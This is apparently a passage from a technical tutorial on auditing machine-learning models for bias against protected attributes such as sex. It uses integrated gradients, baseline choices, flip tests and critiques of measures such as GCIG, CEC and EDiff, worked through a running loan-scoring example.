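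A common way to judge attributions is a deletion test, which removes the top-ranked pixels first and measures how quickly the prediction weakens. Removing a pixel means replacing it with another value, so the test needs a baseline too. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the choice of replacement can favour particular attribution methods. For a linear model, integrated gradients is among the methods that get the best possible deletion score if the test replaces pixels with zeros, but other methods are best if it uses random noise. The same problem arises with the lender's data, where 0 is the code for women. If a test "removes" sex by setting it to 0, it recodes men as women and leaves women unchanged, so it would find that sex has no effect on any woman's score.

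To avoid relying on deletion tests, Geiger and colleagues used three sets of medical images in which the diseased area was already marked, and measured the share of total attribution that fell outside it. A lower share is better.

| Baseline (medical images) | Oesophageal pressure | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 85% | 92% | 65% |
| Uniform random noise | 92% | 94% | 82% |
| Mean of healthy patients | 81% | 91% | 83% |
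| One random healthy patient | 83% | 94% | 75% |
| Expected gradients, 50 training images | 83% | 92% | 75% |
| Generated healthy version of the same patient | 72% | 88% | 61% |

The last row uses one of the two image generators tested, and the other gave similar results. A baseline tailored to the patient did best on all three datasets. Averaging over real people did not always help. On brain scans, expected gradients did worse than a baseline of zeros, and the mean of healthy patients did worse still. That the tailored baseline did best gives some support for comparing an applicant with a similar person. But the generated image removes the signs of disease, whereas an audit needs a baseline that changes the protected attribute.

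Morasso and colleagues tested only synthetic data, including points with two or three features and simulated brain images. In their examples, a baseline on the decision boundary and inside the data gave only positive attributions, while one outside the data gave both positive and negative ones. The location of the baseline can therefore change the sign of an attribution, but the experiments don't measure how often this happens with real loan files.

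The 2021 study by Haug and colleagues is older but closer to an audit, because it used five tabular datasets. One was COMPAS, which holds records of 7,214 criminal defendants and is known for racial bias in its risk scores. They tested integrated gradients and two related methods on a small neural network, and a fourth method on a support vector machine. For each baseline, they replaced the most highly attributed features with random noise and measured how far the model's F1 score fell. A steep fall suggested that the attributions had identified features the model relied on.

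No baseline was best in every test. Constant values, averages over training data, blurred records and records with some added Gaussian noise all did fairly well. Values drawn uniformly from each feature's range did badly, as did the record furthest from the person's own. Haug and colleagues suggest that these two baselines can fall outside the real data or be outliers. Uniformly drawn values had done well in earlier tests on images, so results from images may not carry over to tabular data. On the fraud dataset, all the baselines did equally well.

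These experiments measure whether attributions identify the features that matter to a prediction, but not how much the baseline changes the attribution to sex, age or race. Auditors can measure that on their own model by repeating the calculation with several defensible baselines and reporting the range. For the woman with an income of 0.8, comparison with men whose incomes run from 0 to 1 gives attributions to sex from −0.9 to −1.4, so the baseline changes the size of the penalty but not its sign.

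## Summarising attributions over many people

An attribution of −1.1 to sex describes one woman's score. To draw conclusions about the model, an auditor has to compute attributions for many applicants and summarise them, usually in one of these ways.

- The signed mean by group averages the women's attributions to sex, keeping the signs, and then does the same for the men.
- The mean absolute attribution drops the signs and averages over everybody. It estimates how far sex moves a typical score in either direction.
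- A histogram plots all the individual attributions, with a separate colour for each group.

In the running example, men have a mean income of 0.5 and women 0.25. If we use an opposite-value baseline with income set to the overall mean of 0.4, the attribution to sex for a person with income u has size 0.7 + u/2, and is positive for men and negative for women. The signed means are +0.95 for men and −0.825 for women, and the mean absolute attribution is 0.90. A histogram of the attributions would have one cluster between −1.2 and −0.7 and another between +0.7 and +1.2.

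The histogram is useful because a mean can hide opposite effects within a group. For example, the earlier formula s(1 − 2u) favours poor men and penalises rich ones. Suppose the men's incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the auditor uses a same-person baseline. The men's signed mean is 0, although half of them gain from being male and half lose. Their mean absolute attribution is 0.5, which shows that sex matters but not whom it helps. The histogram shows attributions from −1 to +1, and plotting them against income would show who gains.

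### How the baseline changes the summary

Suppose the auditor takes 100 of the lender's applicants, 60 men and 40 women, who all have an income of 0.8. The baseline income is 0.4 in every row except the last.

| Baseline for sex | Women's mean | Men's mean | Mean over everyone | Mean absolute attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a woman | 0 | +1.1 | +0.66 | 0.66 |
| Always a man | −1.1 | 0 | −0.44 | 0.44 |
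| Midpoint | −0.55 | +0.55 | +0.11 | 0.55 |
| Share of men | −0.66 | +0.44 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Opposite value | −1.1 | +1.1 | +0.22 | 1.1 |
| Same person, other sex | −1.3 | +1.3 | +0.26 | 1.3 |

The mean absolute attribution ranges from 0.44 to 1.3 for the same model and people. Adding more applicants would reduce sampling error but would not narrow this range.

The mean attribution over everyone is close to useless for a protected attribute such as sex, because women's negative attributions cancel men's positive ones. They cancel exactly when the baseline is the share of men.

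Some of the summaries also depend on the proportion of men among the applicants. If 90 of the 100 applicants were men, the mean absolute attribution would fall from 0.53 to about 0.20 with the share of men as the baseline. With a woman as the baseline, it would rise from 0.66 to 0.99. It would stay at 1.1 with the opposite value as the baseline, which helps auditors compare lenders with different customers.

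The choice of baseline can even change the ranking of features. When the baseline has the opposite value for sex, the mean absolute attribution is 1.1 for sex and 1.0 for income, so sex appears more important. When the baseline is a woman, the mean is 0.66 for sex and 0.92 for income. An auditor who reports that sex is the model's most important feature should say which baseline produced the ranking.

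Comparisons between models are more robust, provided that the people and the baseline stay the same. Suppose a second lender uses the same formula but halves both terms that contain sex. Every figure in the table then halves, so the auditor would conclude that sex has half as much effect whichever row they used. (If the two lenders' formulas differed in their interactions, the ratio could depend on the baseline.)

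### The other features and the gap between groups

The auditor should compute the same summaries for every other feature, since the gap between the groups' scores may come mostly from features other than sex. If everyone's attributions use the same baseline, completeness guarantees that the differences between men's and women's mean attributions, summed over all features, equal the difference between their mean scores. Among all the lender's applicants, men score 1.0 on average and women −0.5, a gap of 1.5.

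| Baseline for sex (income 0.4) | Men minus women, sex | Men minus women, income | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of men | 0.875 | 0.625 | 1.5 |
| Always a woman | 0.95 | 0.55 | 1.5 |
| Always a man | 0.825 | 0.675 | 1.5 |
| Opposite value | 1.775 | 0.625 | 2.4 |

The three shared baselines give fairly similar results, with sex accounting for somewhat more of the gap than income does. The opposite-value baseline makes sex's contribution look nearly three times as large as income's, because it measures each person from the opposite sex.

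The breakdown is most useful when effects cancel. Suppose the women earned 0.7 on average and the men 0.3. Both groups would have a mean score of 0.4, leaving no gap to investigate. But with the applicants' average record as the shared baseline, sex would contribute +1.0 in the men's favour and income −1.0. *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity* (2026) makes the same point about image classifiers, and proposes measuring what fraction of the differences between groups cancels when they are added with their signs, which in this example would be all of it.

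*Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, a tutorial for the SHAP software, demonstrates this on 10,000 simulated loan applicants, using SHAP values instead of integrated gradients. In one scenario, the simulated data understate both women's defaults and their job histories. The first error lowers women's predicted risk, through a shopping score that correlates with sex, and the second raises it. Women's and men's average risk scores do not differ measurably, but the breakdown by feature reveals both errors. However, according to the tutorial, if reported income contributes to a gap, the breakdown does not show whether women really earn less or whether the data understate what they earn.

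Explaining a gap in scores also differs from explaining a gap in decisions, because a difference in score changes a decision only if it takes someone across the threshold. Ghosh, Basu and Meel (2022), in *How Biased are Your Features?*, argue that averaging individual explanations over a dataset does not accurately reproduce a gap in approval rates. They instead break down the variance of the decisions within each group, with separate terms for features that act jointly. In their example, a decision tree uses only fitness and income to approve people for health insurance, and it approves 69.5% of young people and 16.5% of the elderly. Of this gap of 0.53, their method assigns 0.355 to fitness, 0.098 to income and 0.055 to the two together, for a total of 0.508.

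### When a small average is misleading

A mean absolute SHAP value near zero does not show that the model ignores the feature. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) construct a function whose output clearly depends on a feature, although the feature's SHAP value is zero at every point where data can occur. This is possible because SHAP mixes values from different records, and the function's designer can choose any output for combinations that never occur in the data. They recommend shuffling each column of the data independently before computing the SHAP values, and prove that a small average over the shuffled records does justify discarding the feature.

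Their proof doesn't cover integrated gradients, which has a similar problem. The term 16.5 × s(1 − s)u is zero for every real applicant, yet it brought one man's attribution to sex down to zero. For a binary attribute, using the same-person baseline is a simpler safeguard. If the mean absolute attribution to sex is then exactly zero, completeness implies that flipping sex would change nobody's score in the sample.

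### Chang and Shokri's census study

In a 2023 ICLR paper, Chang and Shokri used these summaries to study how federated learning affects bias. In federated learning, several parties train a shared model without pooling their data. Each party trains a copy on its own records and sends the updated parameters to a server, which averages them and sends the result back for the next round.

Chang and Shokri report attributions for one task, predicting from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. The data were split by place among 51 parties, representing the 50 states and Puerto Rico, and each party had 1,000 training records and 2,000 test records. The models were two-layer neural networks with 32 neurons in the hidden layer, and sex was one of the inputs. They compared three kinds of training: standalone, in which each party used only its own records; centralised, in which one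 network learned from everyone's records; and federated.

The table shows two gaps between women and men, each averaged over the parties. The demographic-parity gap is the difference in how often the model predicts a high income. The equalized-odds gap is the same difference among people with the same actual outcome, using whichever outcome gives the larger difference.

| Training | Accuracy | Equalized-odds gap | Demographic-parity gap |
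|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone | 0.738 | 0.146 | 0.167 |
| Centralised | 0.787 | 0.177 | 0.203 |
| Federated | 0.785 | 0.198 | 0.217 |

Federated training made the networks more accurate than standalone training did, but it also widened both gaps. It did worse on both than centralised training, which used the same records. (On two other census tasks, about health insurance and employment, federated training narrowed the gaps between women and men.)

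To find out whether the networks' use of sex caused the gaps, Chang and Shokri computed integrated gradients for the high-income prediction. The baseline had the opposite value for sex and the test-set average for the other features, so a 28-year-old woman was compared with a man of average age. Chang and Shokri say they chose the averages following the suggestions of Sundararajan and colleagues, who actually recommend a baseline with a near-zero score and no signal. Averages are still a reasonable choice for census data.

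The histograms cover the party with the largest gap in standalone training. In the standalone and federated networks, sex had a large attribution, positive on average for men and negative for women. No other feature had a larger one, and the attributions to the other features were similar for both sexes. Chang and Shokri concluded that the large gaps came mainly from disparate treatment rather than from differences between women and men in the other features.

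The opposite signs add little to this argument, because an opposite-value baseline would produce them even if sex had a tiny effect. The size of the attribution is better evidence, but the comparison with other features is uneven, because this baseline doubles the difference between the groups only for sex.

The similar attributions to the other features are more informative, because the shared averages don't force the groups' attributions to differ or match. But small differences could still add up across features. The encoded data had 54 columns, and a difference of 0.02 in the same direction in each of 50 columns would add up to 1. Repeating the calculation with one baseline for everybody would remove this uncertainty, since the differences would then have to add up to the gap in the networks' average outputs.

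The comparison between kinds of training is more reliable, because the forced signs and the doubling affect all the networks in the same way. For this party, the standalone network depended most on sex, the federated network less and the centralised network least. The mean absolute attribution to sex rose during standalone training and fell during centralised training. In federated training it hardly changed after 100 rounds and stayed well above the centralised level.

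But this party was not typical. The table shows that the standalone networks had the smallest gaps on average over all 51 parties, so the histograms can't explain why federated training widened the average gap. Attributions measured in log-odds also depend on the scale of a network's outputs. Doubling all its log-odds would double every attribution without changing its predictions at a 50% threshold. A network trained on only 1,000 records might be overconfident in this way, which would inflate its attribution to sex along with all the others.

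### Scaling the weights attached to sex

Chang and Shokri also tested their explanation by changing the trained federated network. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies every input by a weight. They multiplied only the weights applied directly to sex, 104 of 1,792 parameters, by a constant.

| Multiplied by | Accuracy | Equalized-odds gap | Demographic-parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 0.785 | 0.198 | 0.217 |
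| 0.1 | 0.779 | 0.05 | 0.067 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.78 |

Multiplying these weights by 0.1 has the same effect as feeding the network a tenth of the usual value for sex. In the running example, the formula would use s = 0.1 for the man with an income of 0.8, and he would score 0.73 instead of 1.9. His advantage over a woman with the same income would shrink from 1.3 to 0.13, and the lender would refuse them both.

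This is the strongest evidence in the study that the network treated women and men differently because of their sex. The test needs no baseline, and it measures the effect on predictions directly, so overconfident scores don't distort it. About 70% of the demographic-parity gap disappeared even though the other features were unchanged. Accuracy fell by only 0.6 percentage points, so the network had gained little from relying on sex. When Chang and Shokri scaled other first-layer parameters as a control, the gaps barely changed.

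The remaining gap of 0.067 could come from the other features or from the tenth of the signal that was left. Multiplying by 0 would have separated the two. The result for 10 says less about the original network, because it amplifies the sex signal far beyond anything the network met in training. It does confirm that these weights can control the gap. (The number 104 is puzzling. With 32 neurons in the hidden layer, each input column has 32 weights, and 104 is not a multiple of 32.)

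The same weights may explain how bias spreads between parties. When the most biased party trained the shared network on its own records, the weights attached to sex and the attribution to sex both grew. Training by the least biased party reduced both. The server then averaged the parameters and sent the result to every party. Chang and Shokri found a moderate correlation across parties between the gap in a party's standalone network and the size of these weights after that party's last round of local training.

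Scaling tests the network without retraining it. A network retrained without the sex column could reproduce part of the gap through proxies for sex, a case that Chang and Shokri leave to future work.

### Later uses

Later studies have taken up different parts of this approach. *Investigating Social Bias Propagation in Federated Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* studies how bias spreads between parties that jointly train a language model, but Zhao, Fang and colleagues measure this bias with stereotype tests instead of attributions. Popoola and Sheppard use integrated gradients to compare groups.

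In *From Arraignment to Resolution*, Rosen and Culotta (2026) average integrated gradients over many criminal cases. Their model predicts what will happen at the next hearing, such as a guilty plea or the setting of bail, and they trained it on 2,533 cases from one US city. They report the average size of the attribution for each of 11 groups of inputs. The average is 110.7 for the text of the clerk's notes, 42.0 for the current charges, 3.6 for the defendant's race, gender and age together, and 0.4 for the number of prior cases.

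The sizes of these attributions depend on how many numbers represent each input. The clerk's notes enter the model as 768 numbers, the defendant's demographics as 32 and the prior cases as one. Dividing each attribution by its input's count is a crude correction, but it would put prior cases (0.43) ahead of demographics (0.11).

Rosen and Culotta also changed one input at a time and recorded how far the predicted probabilities moved. By this measure, prior cases had the largest effect, with an average shift of 0.0032, compared with 0.0017 for age and 0.0009 for race. The raw attributions had ranked prior cases last of the 11 groups. An auditor who relied on them would have concluded that defendants' demographics affected the predictions more than their prior cases did.

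## Comparing how a model weighs the other features in two groups

A classifier can also treat women and men differently by giving other features, such as income, different weights for each sex. For each unit of income, the lender in the running example adds 2 points to a woman's score and 3 points to a man's.

Unequal weights can be present even when two people get the same score. Suppose a second lender looks at income u and length of employment h, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and computes

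F(s, u, h) = u + 2h + s(u − h).

The score is u + 2h for women and 2u + h for men. A woman and a man with u = h = 0.5 both score 1.5, so they get the same decision, and a flip test on either of them gives 0. But if their incomes (u) both rise to 0.9, his score goes up by 0.8 and hers by only 0.4. A flip test on their new records would reveal the difference, so an auditor who tests a varied set of applicants will notice that something is wrong. Attributions might also show which features are responsible, which the flip test doesn't do.

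Popoola and Sheppard use the term "hidden procedural bias" for cases where a model reaches the same prediction by different reasoning. In 2026 they published two methods for measuring it with integrated gradients. Group Counterfactual Integrated Gradients (GCIG), from March, keeps the person fixed and changes the baseline from one group's average to the other's. Counterfactual Explanation Consistency (CEC), from May, instead compares two people and requires the same baseline for both.

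A linear model that ignores sex is a good test of both because the correct answer is known. The model gives each feature the same weight for everybody, so a method that measures unequal weights should find no difference between the sexes.

### One person and two baselines

For each true outcome y (such as repaid or defaulted) and each group g, GCIG uses the baseline

b(y, g) = the mean record of the people in group g whose outcome was y.

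A woman who repaid her loan is compared once with the average woman who repaid and once with the average man who repaid, which gives two lists of attributions. The method divides each list by its length (the square root of the sum of its squares), so that only the proportions between the features count:

v(g) = IG(x; b(y, g)) / ‖IG(x; b(y, g))‖.

A person's disparity is proportional to the distance between v(0) and v(1), and the GCIG score averages these disparities over many people. Popoola and Sheppard add the score and a penalty for unequal error rates to a network's training loss. They call this training method FairX and tested it on four public datasets.

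| Dataset | GCIG score, ordinary training | GCIG score, FairX | F1, ordinary training | F1, FairX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.190 | 0.066 | 0.830 | 0.833 |
| COMPAS | 0.193 | 0.034 | 0.967 | 0.967 |
| Adult (census income) | 0.191 | 0.054 | 0.669 | 0.676 |
| Bank Marketing | 0.169 | 0.057 | 0.538 | 0.534 |

FairX greatly lowers the GCIG score and hardly changes F1, which combines precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) with recall (the share of actual positives that the model finds). The meaning of a lower GCIG score is less clear.

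Suppose a linear model F = x₁ + x₂ scores a person with the record (3, 3), and the group means are (1, 2) and (2, 1). The attributions are (2, 1) with the first mean as the baseline and (1, 2) with the second. After each is divided by its length, they are about 0.63 apart. GCIG therefore reports a disparity, although the model applies the same formula to everyone and gives both group means the same score.

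The second lender uses different weights for women and men, yet its distance can be lower than that of the model that ignores the group. Suppose its female and male applicants have the same averages, 0.3 for both income and employment. For a woman with u = h = 0.5, the attributions to income and employment are 0.2 and 0.4 with the average woman as the baseline, and 0.3 and 0.3 with the average man. The distance is about 0.32, half that of the model that ignores the group.

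The reason is that, in a linear model, the two attributions to feature k differ by

w_k × (b_k(y, 1) − b_k(y, 0)),

the feature's weight times the gap between the group means. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, derive the penalty for a linear model from the same expression, and argue that it targets group-dependent reasoning that has no legitimate predictive justification. But nothing in the expression depends on whether the feature predicts repayment. If men who repaid earn more on average than women who repaid, the penalty pushes the weight on income down, however useful income is. GCIG thus measures how far a model relies on features whose averages differ between the groups, which has more to do with disparate impact than with disparate treatment. Popoola and Sheppard themselves note that it tests sensitivity to the group context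 and not the effect of changing a person's own attribute.

Popoola and Sheppard also compared the GCIG score with the equalized-odds gap over 140 training runs. The correlation was 0.244, so the gap accounts for about 6% of the variation in the score. On COMPAS the correlation was slightly negative (−0.117), and on German Credit it was 0.383. They conclude that equal error rates don't guarantee similar reasoning. The second lender shows that this is true, but the weak correlation is poor evidence for it, because a score that measured something other than unequal reasoning would also correlate weakly with the gap.

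### Does the COMPAS result come from leakage?

An F1 of 0.967 on COMPAS is suspiciously high, because models usually predict correctly whether a defendant will reoffend only about two thirds of the time. The cause may be leakage, where one of the inputs reveals the outcome. The public COMPAS file has columns about later arrests, and a network that received one of them could predict reoffending almost perfectly. Popoola and Sheppard report using 18 features but don't list them, so leakage is only a suspicion. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*, used 7 features for the same number of defendants.

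Leakage would also make the GCIG score hard to interpret. A column that reveals the outcome has nearly the same value for everyone with the same outcome, so its value barely differs between the person and either baseline, and its attribution is close to zero. The score would then compare only the attributions to the remaining features, which add little to the network's accuracy.

Another reason for caution with COMPAS is that ordinary training had a GCIG score of 0.030 in a separate experiment, instead of 0.193. The 0.030 score is lower than the 0.034 that FairX achieved in the main comparison.

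### Two people and one baseline

CEC starts by finding each person a counterpart in the other group. The user first selects the financial features, which must reflect the ability to repay, be lawful to use, and not be strong proxies for the protected attribute. Income and credit score qualify, but a home address doesn't. The method standardises these features and picks

x̃ = the person i with aᵢ = 1 − a and yᵢ = y who is closest to x on the financial features,

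where a is the person's group and y the true outcome. The user can reject matches that are too far apart.

Popoola and Sheppard explain the choice of baseline with an example. One person earns $60,000 and belongs to a group that averages $50,000. The counterpart earns $62,000 and belongs to a group that averages $55,000. If each person's baseline is their own group's average, the attributions to income are proportional to 10 and 7, although the model weighs income identically for both. If both people have the first group's average as their baseline, the attributions are proportional to 10 and 12, and the difference of 2 is simply the difference in their incomes. (In the first comparison, the gap between the group averages adds 5 and the incomes take 2 away.)

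By this reasoning, GCIG is seriously flawed because, in a linear model, the disparity it reports comes entirely from the difference between group baselines, which the later paper treats as an error to remove.

CEC therefore uses one baseline b for both people, the mean record for the first person's group and outcome. The score for the pair is

CEC(x, x̃) = ½ × ‖ IG(x; b)/‖IG(x; b)‖ − IG(x̃; b)/‖IG(x̃; b)‖ ‖.

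It is 0 if the attributions have the same proportions and 1 if they are exactly opposite. As with GCIG, networks can learn to minimise it. The table includes AUC, the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one.

| Dataset | CEC score, ordinary training | CEC score, CEC training | AUC, ordinary training | AUC, CEC training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.559 | 0.208 | 0.735 | 0.693 |
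| Adult | 0.478 | 0.083 | 0.907 | 0.876 |
| US mortgages, 2024 | 0.360 | 0.159 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Synthetic | 0.293 | 0.275 | 0.992 | 0.996 |

(For mortgages, the paper's discussion gives the reduced score as 0.26. The AUC of 0.998 also raises the same suspicion of leakage as the COMPAS result.)

This method also gives a misleading result for the linear model. Let F = x₁ + x₂ again, with the shared baseline (50, 50) and two matched people, (51, 50) and (50, 51). Their attributions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are perpendicular, so the CEC score is about 0.71. That is worse than the average for ordinary training on German Credit, even though the model ignores the group and gives both people, whose records are almost the same, a score of 101.

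This happens because both people are close to the baseline, so their attributions are tiny, and dividing by length turns a tiny difference between them into a large one. If the two people were further from the baseline, at (71, 70) and (70, 71), their attributions would be (21, 20) and (20, 21) and the score would be only 0.02. Popoola and Sheppard accept that a model that treats everyone alike can have a score above zero, but they wrongly say that the quality of the match limits the score. People at (50.01, 50) and (50, 50.01) are a far better match than the first pair and still score 0.71.

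The synthetic data suggest that this matters in practice. The true outcomes in these data depend only on financial features, which have the same distribution in both groups, and the ordinary network predicts those outcomes almost perfectly. Yet its CEC score is 0.293, and the method classifies 38.9% of people as getting the same prediction through different reasoning. CEC training lowers these figures only to 0.275 and 30.0%. The network may have learned to use some proxies, but much of the score probably comes from ordinary differences between matched people. Popoola and Sheppard write in *MESD* (2026), which presents another of their measures, that different people's explanations should differ because their features differ.

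An auditor can estimate how much of a CEC score is noise by also matching each woman to the most similar other woman, and each man to the most similar other man. If these pairs have about the same average score as the mixed pairs, the score isn't evidence of unequal treatment.

### What the theorem about shared baselines can show

Popoola and Sheppard support the shared baseline with a theorem. It assumes that the slope of the score with respect to feature k is nearly constant along the lines from the baseline to both people. Then

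IG_k(x; b) − IG_k(x̃; b) ≈ (x_k − x̃_k) × slope.

The baseline no longer appears, as intended. But if the slope is the same along both lines, the model gives the feature the same weight for both people. The theorem therefore covers only models without the bias that CEC is supposed to find, and the right-hand side reflects only the difference between the two records.

The lender in the running example violates the assumption. The woman has an income of 0.8, and the matched man has an income of 0.75. The shared baseline is the average woman, whose income is 0.25. (This ignores the split by outcome.) The woman's attribution for income is 2 × 0.55 = 1.10. The man's is 2.5 × 0.5 = 1.25, because the slope rises from 2 to 3 along the path from the baseline woman to him and averages 2.5. The difference is −0.15, but the theorem's formula predicts 0.05 × 2 = +0.10. The unequal weights account for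 the other −0.25.

An auditor could subtract the predicted difference in this way and study the remainder. The CEC score doesn't subtract it, so harmless differences between people inflate the score. The remainder would still not be conclusive, because a model that ignores sex can have different slopes for two people with different incomes if income affects its output less at higher incomes.

### How much accuracy does CEC cost?

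Popoola and Sheppard say CEC training reduces performance only modestly, partly because F1 on German Credit falls only from 0.826 to 0.815. About 70% of the applicants in that dataset are good risks, so a lender that accepted everybody would have a precision of 0.7 and a recall of 1, and so an F1 of 1.4/1.7 = 0.8235. This is higher than the CEC-trained network's F1, which makes F1 weak evidence of whether the network can still tell good risks from bad ones. The fall in AUC from 0.735 to 0.693 is more informative.

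In another experiment on German Credit, they trained a network with the CEC penalty but no penalty for unequal error rates. Its equalized-odds gap fell to exactly 0, and they suggest that consistent reasoning naturally promotes equal outcomes. But that gap and the network's F1 of 0.8235 are both what one would expect if it accepted every applicant. They report a similar problem with strong CEC penalties, which pushed networks towards predicting the same outcome for nearly everyone.

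### Comparing whole distributions of attributions

In an earlier approach that doesn't pair people, Mougan, State and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Demographic Parity*, compute Shapley values for everyone and leave out the one for the protected attribute. They then train a second classifier, the inspector, to guess each person's group from the remaining values. If its AUC is significantly above 0.5, the level of chance, they conclude that the model violates equal treatment. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, a doctoral thesis by one of the co-authors, even says that such a result proves that the model treats the groups differently.

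One of Mougan and colleagues' own examples shows why this is too strong. The model is again F = x₁ + x₂. In one group x₁ averages 2 and x₂ averages −2, and in the other group the two distributions are swapped. The scores have the same distribution in both groups, but the attributions don't, so an inspector could use the attributions to tell the groups apart. Mougan and colleagues use the example to show that equal outcomes can hide unequal treatment. Yet any two people with the same x₁ and x₂ get the same score and the same attributions, whichever group they belong to. The inspector has detected a difference between the groups' features, which carries through to the attributions.

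The test has an advantage over comparing the groups' records directly, because it disregards features that the model doesn't use. In a simulation where the groups differed only in such a feature, the inspector performed close to chance. On US census data, it pointed to education as a major source of the differences by race. This helps to find proxies, but it doesn't show that a year of education counts for more in one group than in another. *Fairness and Explainability* (2022) had already called the link between bias and the distance between the groups' distributions of explanations controversial, since explanations naturally vary from person to person.

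Wang and colleagues reduce this problem by matching people first. They pick 50 people at random from each group, match each with the most similar person in the other group, and test whether the attributions of the resulting 100 pairs have the same distribution in both groups. They mainly use SHAP but also tried integrated gradients. Random mismatches matter less here than in CEC, because a man who earns slightly more than his counterpart in one pair offsets a man who earns slightly less in another. Systematic mismatches remain a problem, because if men earn more throughout the data, a woman's closest male match will often earn a little more than she does.

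To validate the test, they trained "fair" networks only on features that had little correlation with the protected attribute, and "unfair" ones that clearly favoured one group. The test separated the two kinds on a synthetic dataset and eight real ones. This is weaker support than it seems, because the groups hardly differed in the features that the fair networks used, so a test that only detected differences between the people in the two groups would also have passed.

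### Attribution gaps that cancel in the score

In the example with swapped distributions, the groups have very different attributions but the same average score. *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity*, from November 2026, gives a formula for such cases. Among people with the same true outcome, let D_k be the difference between a group's mean attribution to feature k and the overall mean. The group's difference in score is then the sum of the D_k with their signs, and the share that cancels is

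C = 1 − |Σ D_k| / Σ |D_k|.

The formula is exact for the networks in the study, which have a linear last layer, when the attributions are to that layer's inputs. It also holds for integrated gradients with one shared baseline, because integrated gradients satisfy completeness.

The researchers trained 960 networks to detect skin cancer or glaucoma, some with a penalty on Σ |D_k| as well as one on unequal outputs. Among networks of comparable accuracy, the extra penalty lowered the best achievable equalized-odds difference by 9.0% to 38.7%. In one comparison on skin images, C fell from 0.735 to 0.347. Reducing the hidden gaps can help equalise error rates, at least on these two tasks.

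A high C isn't enough to tell why the attributions differ. In the example with swapped distributions, the gaps between the groups are 4 points in opposite directions, so C is 1 even though the model ignores the group. C is also 1 for the second lender if all its applicants have u = h = 0.5 and the baseline is a woman with zeros for both features. Men's attributions are then 0.25 higher than women's for income and 0.25 lower for employment, because the model weighs these features differently for men and women.

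### Comparing the same person as a woman and as a man

A flip of the protected attribute can separate these two cases. Germino, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Difference*, compute every person's attributions twice, once with each value of the protected attribute, and define

EDiff = the average over people of Σ_k |φ_k(x with A = 0) − φ_k(x with A = 1)|,

where A is the protected attribute and φ_k the attribution to feature k. They use FastSHAP, a fast approximation to SHAP, but the same comparison works with integrated gradients. If the model ignores sex, its slopes are the same for both versions of the record, so the attributions are identical and the difference is exactly 0. EDiff thus passes the test that GCIG and CEC fail.

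It also detects the second lender's unequal weights. For an applicant with u = h = 0.5, we compare each version of the record with a baseline that has the same sex and zeros for both other features. The attributions are 0.5 for income and 1.0 for employment when the applicant is a woman, and 1.0 and 0.5 when the applicant is a man. The flip test gives 0, but the absolute differences between these attributions add up to 1 and show which features the lender weighs differently.

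For the lender in the running example, an applicant with an income of 0.8 has an income attribution of 0.8 as a woman and 1.2 as a man when the baseline is someone of the same sex with the mean income of 0.4. Both baselines have the same income, so a difference between the groups' average incomes doesn't affect the comparison. If the auditor used the female baseline for both versions of the applicant, the man's attribution would be only 1.0, because the path to him would start at the lower slope for women.

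Germino and colleagues give an example from a dataset on who passes the US bar exam. Two networks predicted success for women and men at almost equal rates. The first had a gap of 0.0003 and an EDiff of 0.43, and the second had a gap of 0.0027 and an EDiff of 0.03. The first was trained adversarially to equalise the rates, and it did so partly by lowering men's scores for being men, which offset their advantage on other features. An auditor who looked only at the rates would have preferred the first network, even though it relied more on sex.

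Like the flip test, EDiff may rely on altered records that match few, if any, real people. It is also always 0 for a model that doesn't use sex as an input.

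## Checking an attribution against other tests

An auditor should run the flip test first because it takes the least computation of the checks and, unlike an attribution to sex, doesn't depend on the baseline or on the path from the baseline to the person.

### The flip test on every record

The auditor copies the applicant file, switches each applicant's recorded sex, leaves the other columns unchanged and runs the model on the copy. This takes one extra model run per applicant and no gradients.

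Suppose the file holds 100 of the lender's applicants. The 60 men have incomes spread evenly from 0 to just under 1. Of the 40 women, 38 earn less than 0.5 and two earn 0.8.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 60 | 40 |
| Scores that change | 60 (all fall) | 40 (all rise) |
| Accepted with their real sex | 30 | 0 |
| Accepted with the other sex | 0 | 2 |
| Decisions that change | 30 | 2 |

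Every score changes by at least half a point, but only 32 decisions change, and 30 of those are men's. The 38 poorer women earn too little for the lender to accept them even if they were men. All 40 women still have lower scores because of their sex, and more of them would be refused a loan because of it if the lender lowered its threshold. An auditor who counted only women's changed decisions would find two, and might wrongly conclude that the lender's use of sex hardly matters to women. Auditors should therefore report changed scores as well as changed decisions, separately for each group and direction of change.

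If the flip test changes no scores but integrated gradients gives sex a non-zero attribution, the attribution must come from records other than the applicants' own, such as those with values of sex between 0 and 1. If flipping sex changes a person's score but the attribution is zero, the baseline may have the same sex as the person, or opposite effects may have cancelled along the line between the baseline and the person's record. If the two results differ only in size, that is normal when sex interacts with other features. When the tests conflict over whether sex itself changed someone's score, the flip test result should take precedence because it measures that change directly.

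A flip test that finds nothing covers only the records in the file, so the file should be large and varied.

### Does it matter if the flipped person doesn't exist?

The auditor flips the column for sex only to find out how the model uses it. Flipped records can show this even though, as Popoola and Sheppard object, they may describe people who don't exist. That objection would be serious if the test were meant to predict how a woman's life would have gone had she been a man.

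The objection still partly applies to records unlike any in the training data, so the auditor can report results separately for flipped records that have a close real counterpart. If the women with close male counterparts lose about as much as the others, unusual records don't explain the effect. If only the unusual records show an effect, the evidence is much weaker.

Comparing matched pairs of real people avoids invented records, but the two people also differ in other ways. Popoola and Sheppard don't claim that their matches show causal effects. They also point out that lenders observe repayment only for applicants they approved. Matching on repayment therefore leaves out refused applicants, who are the most likely to complain.

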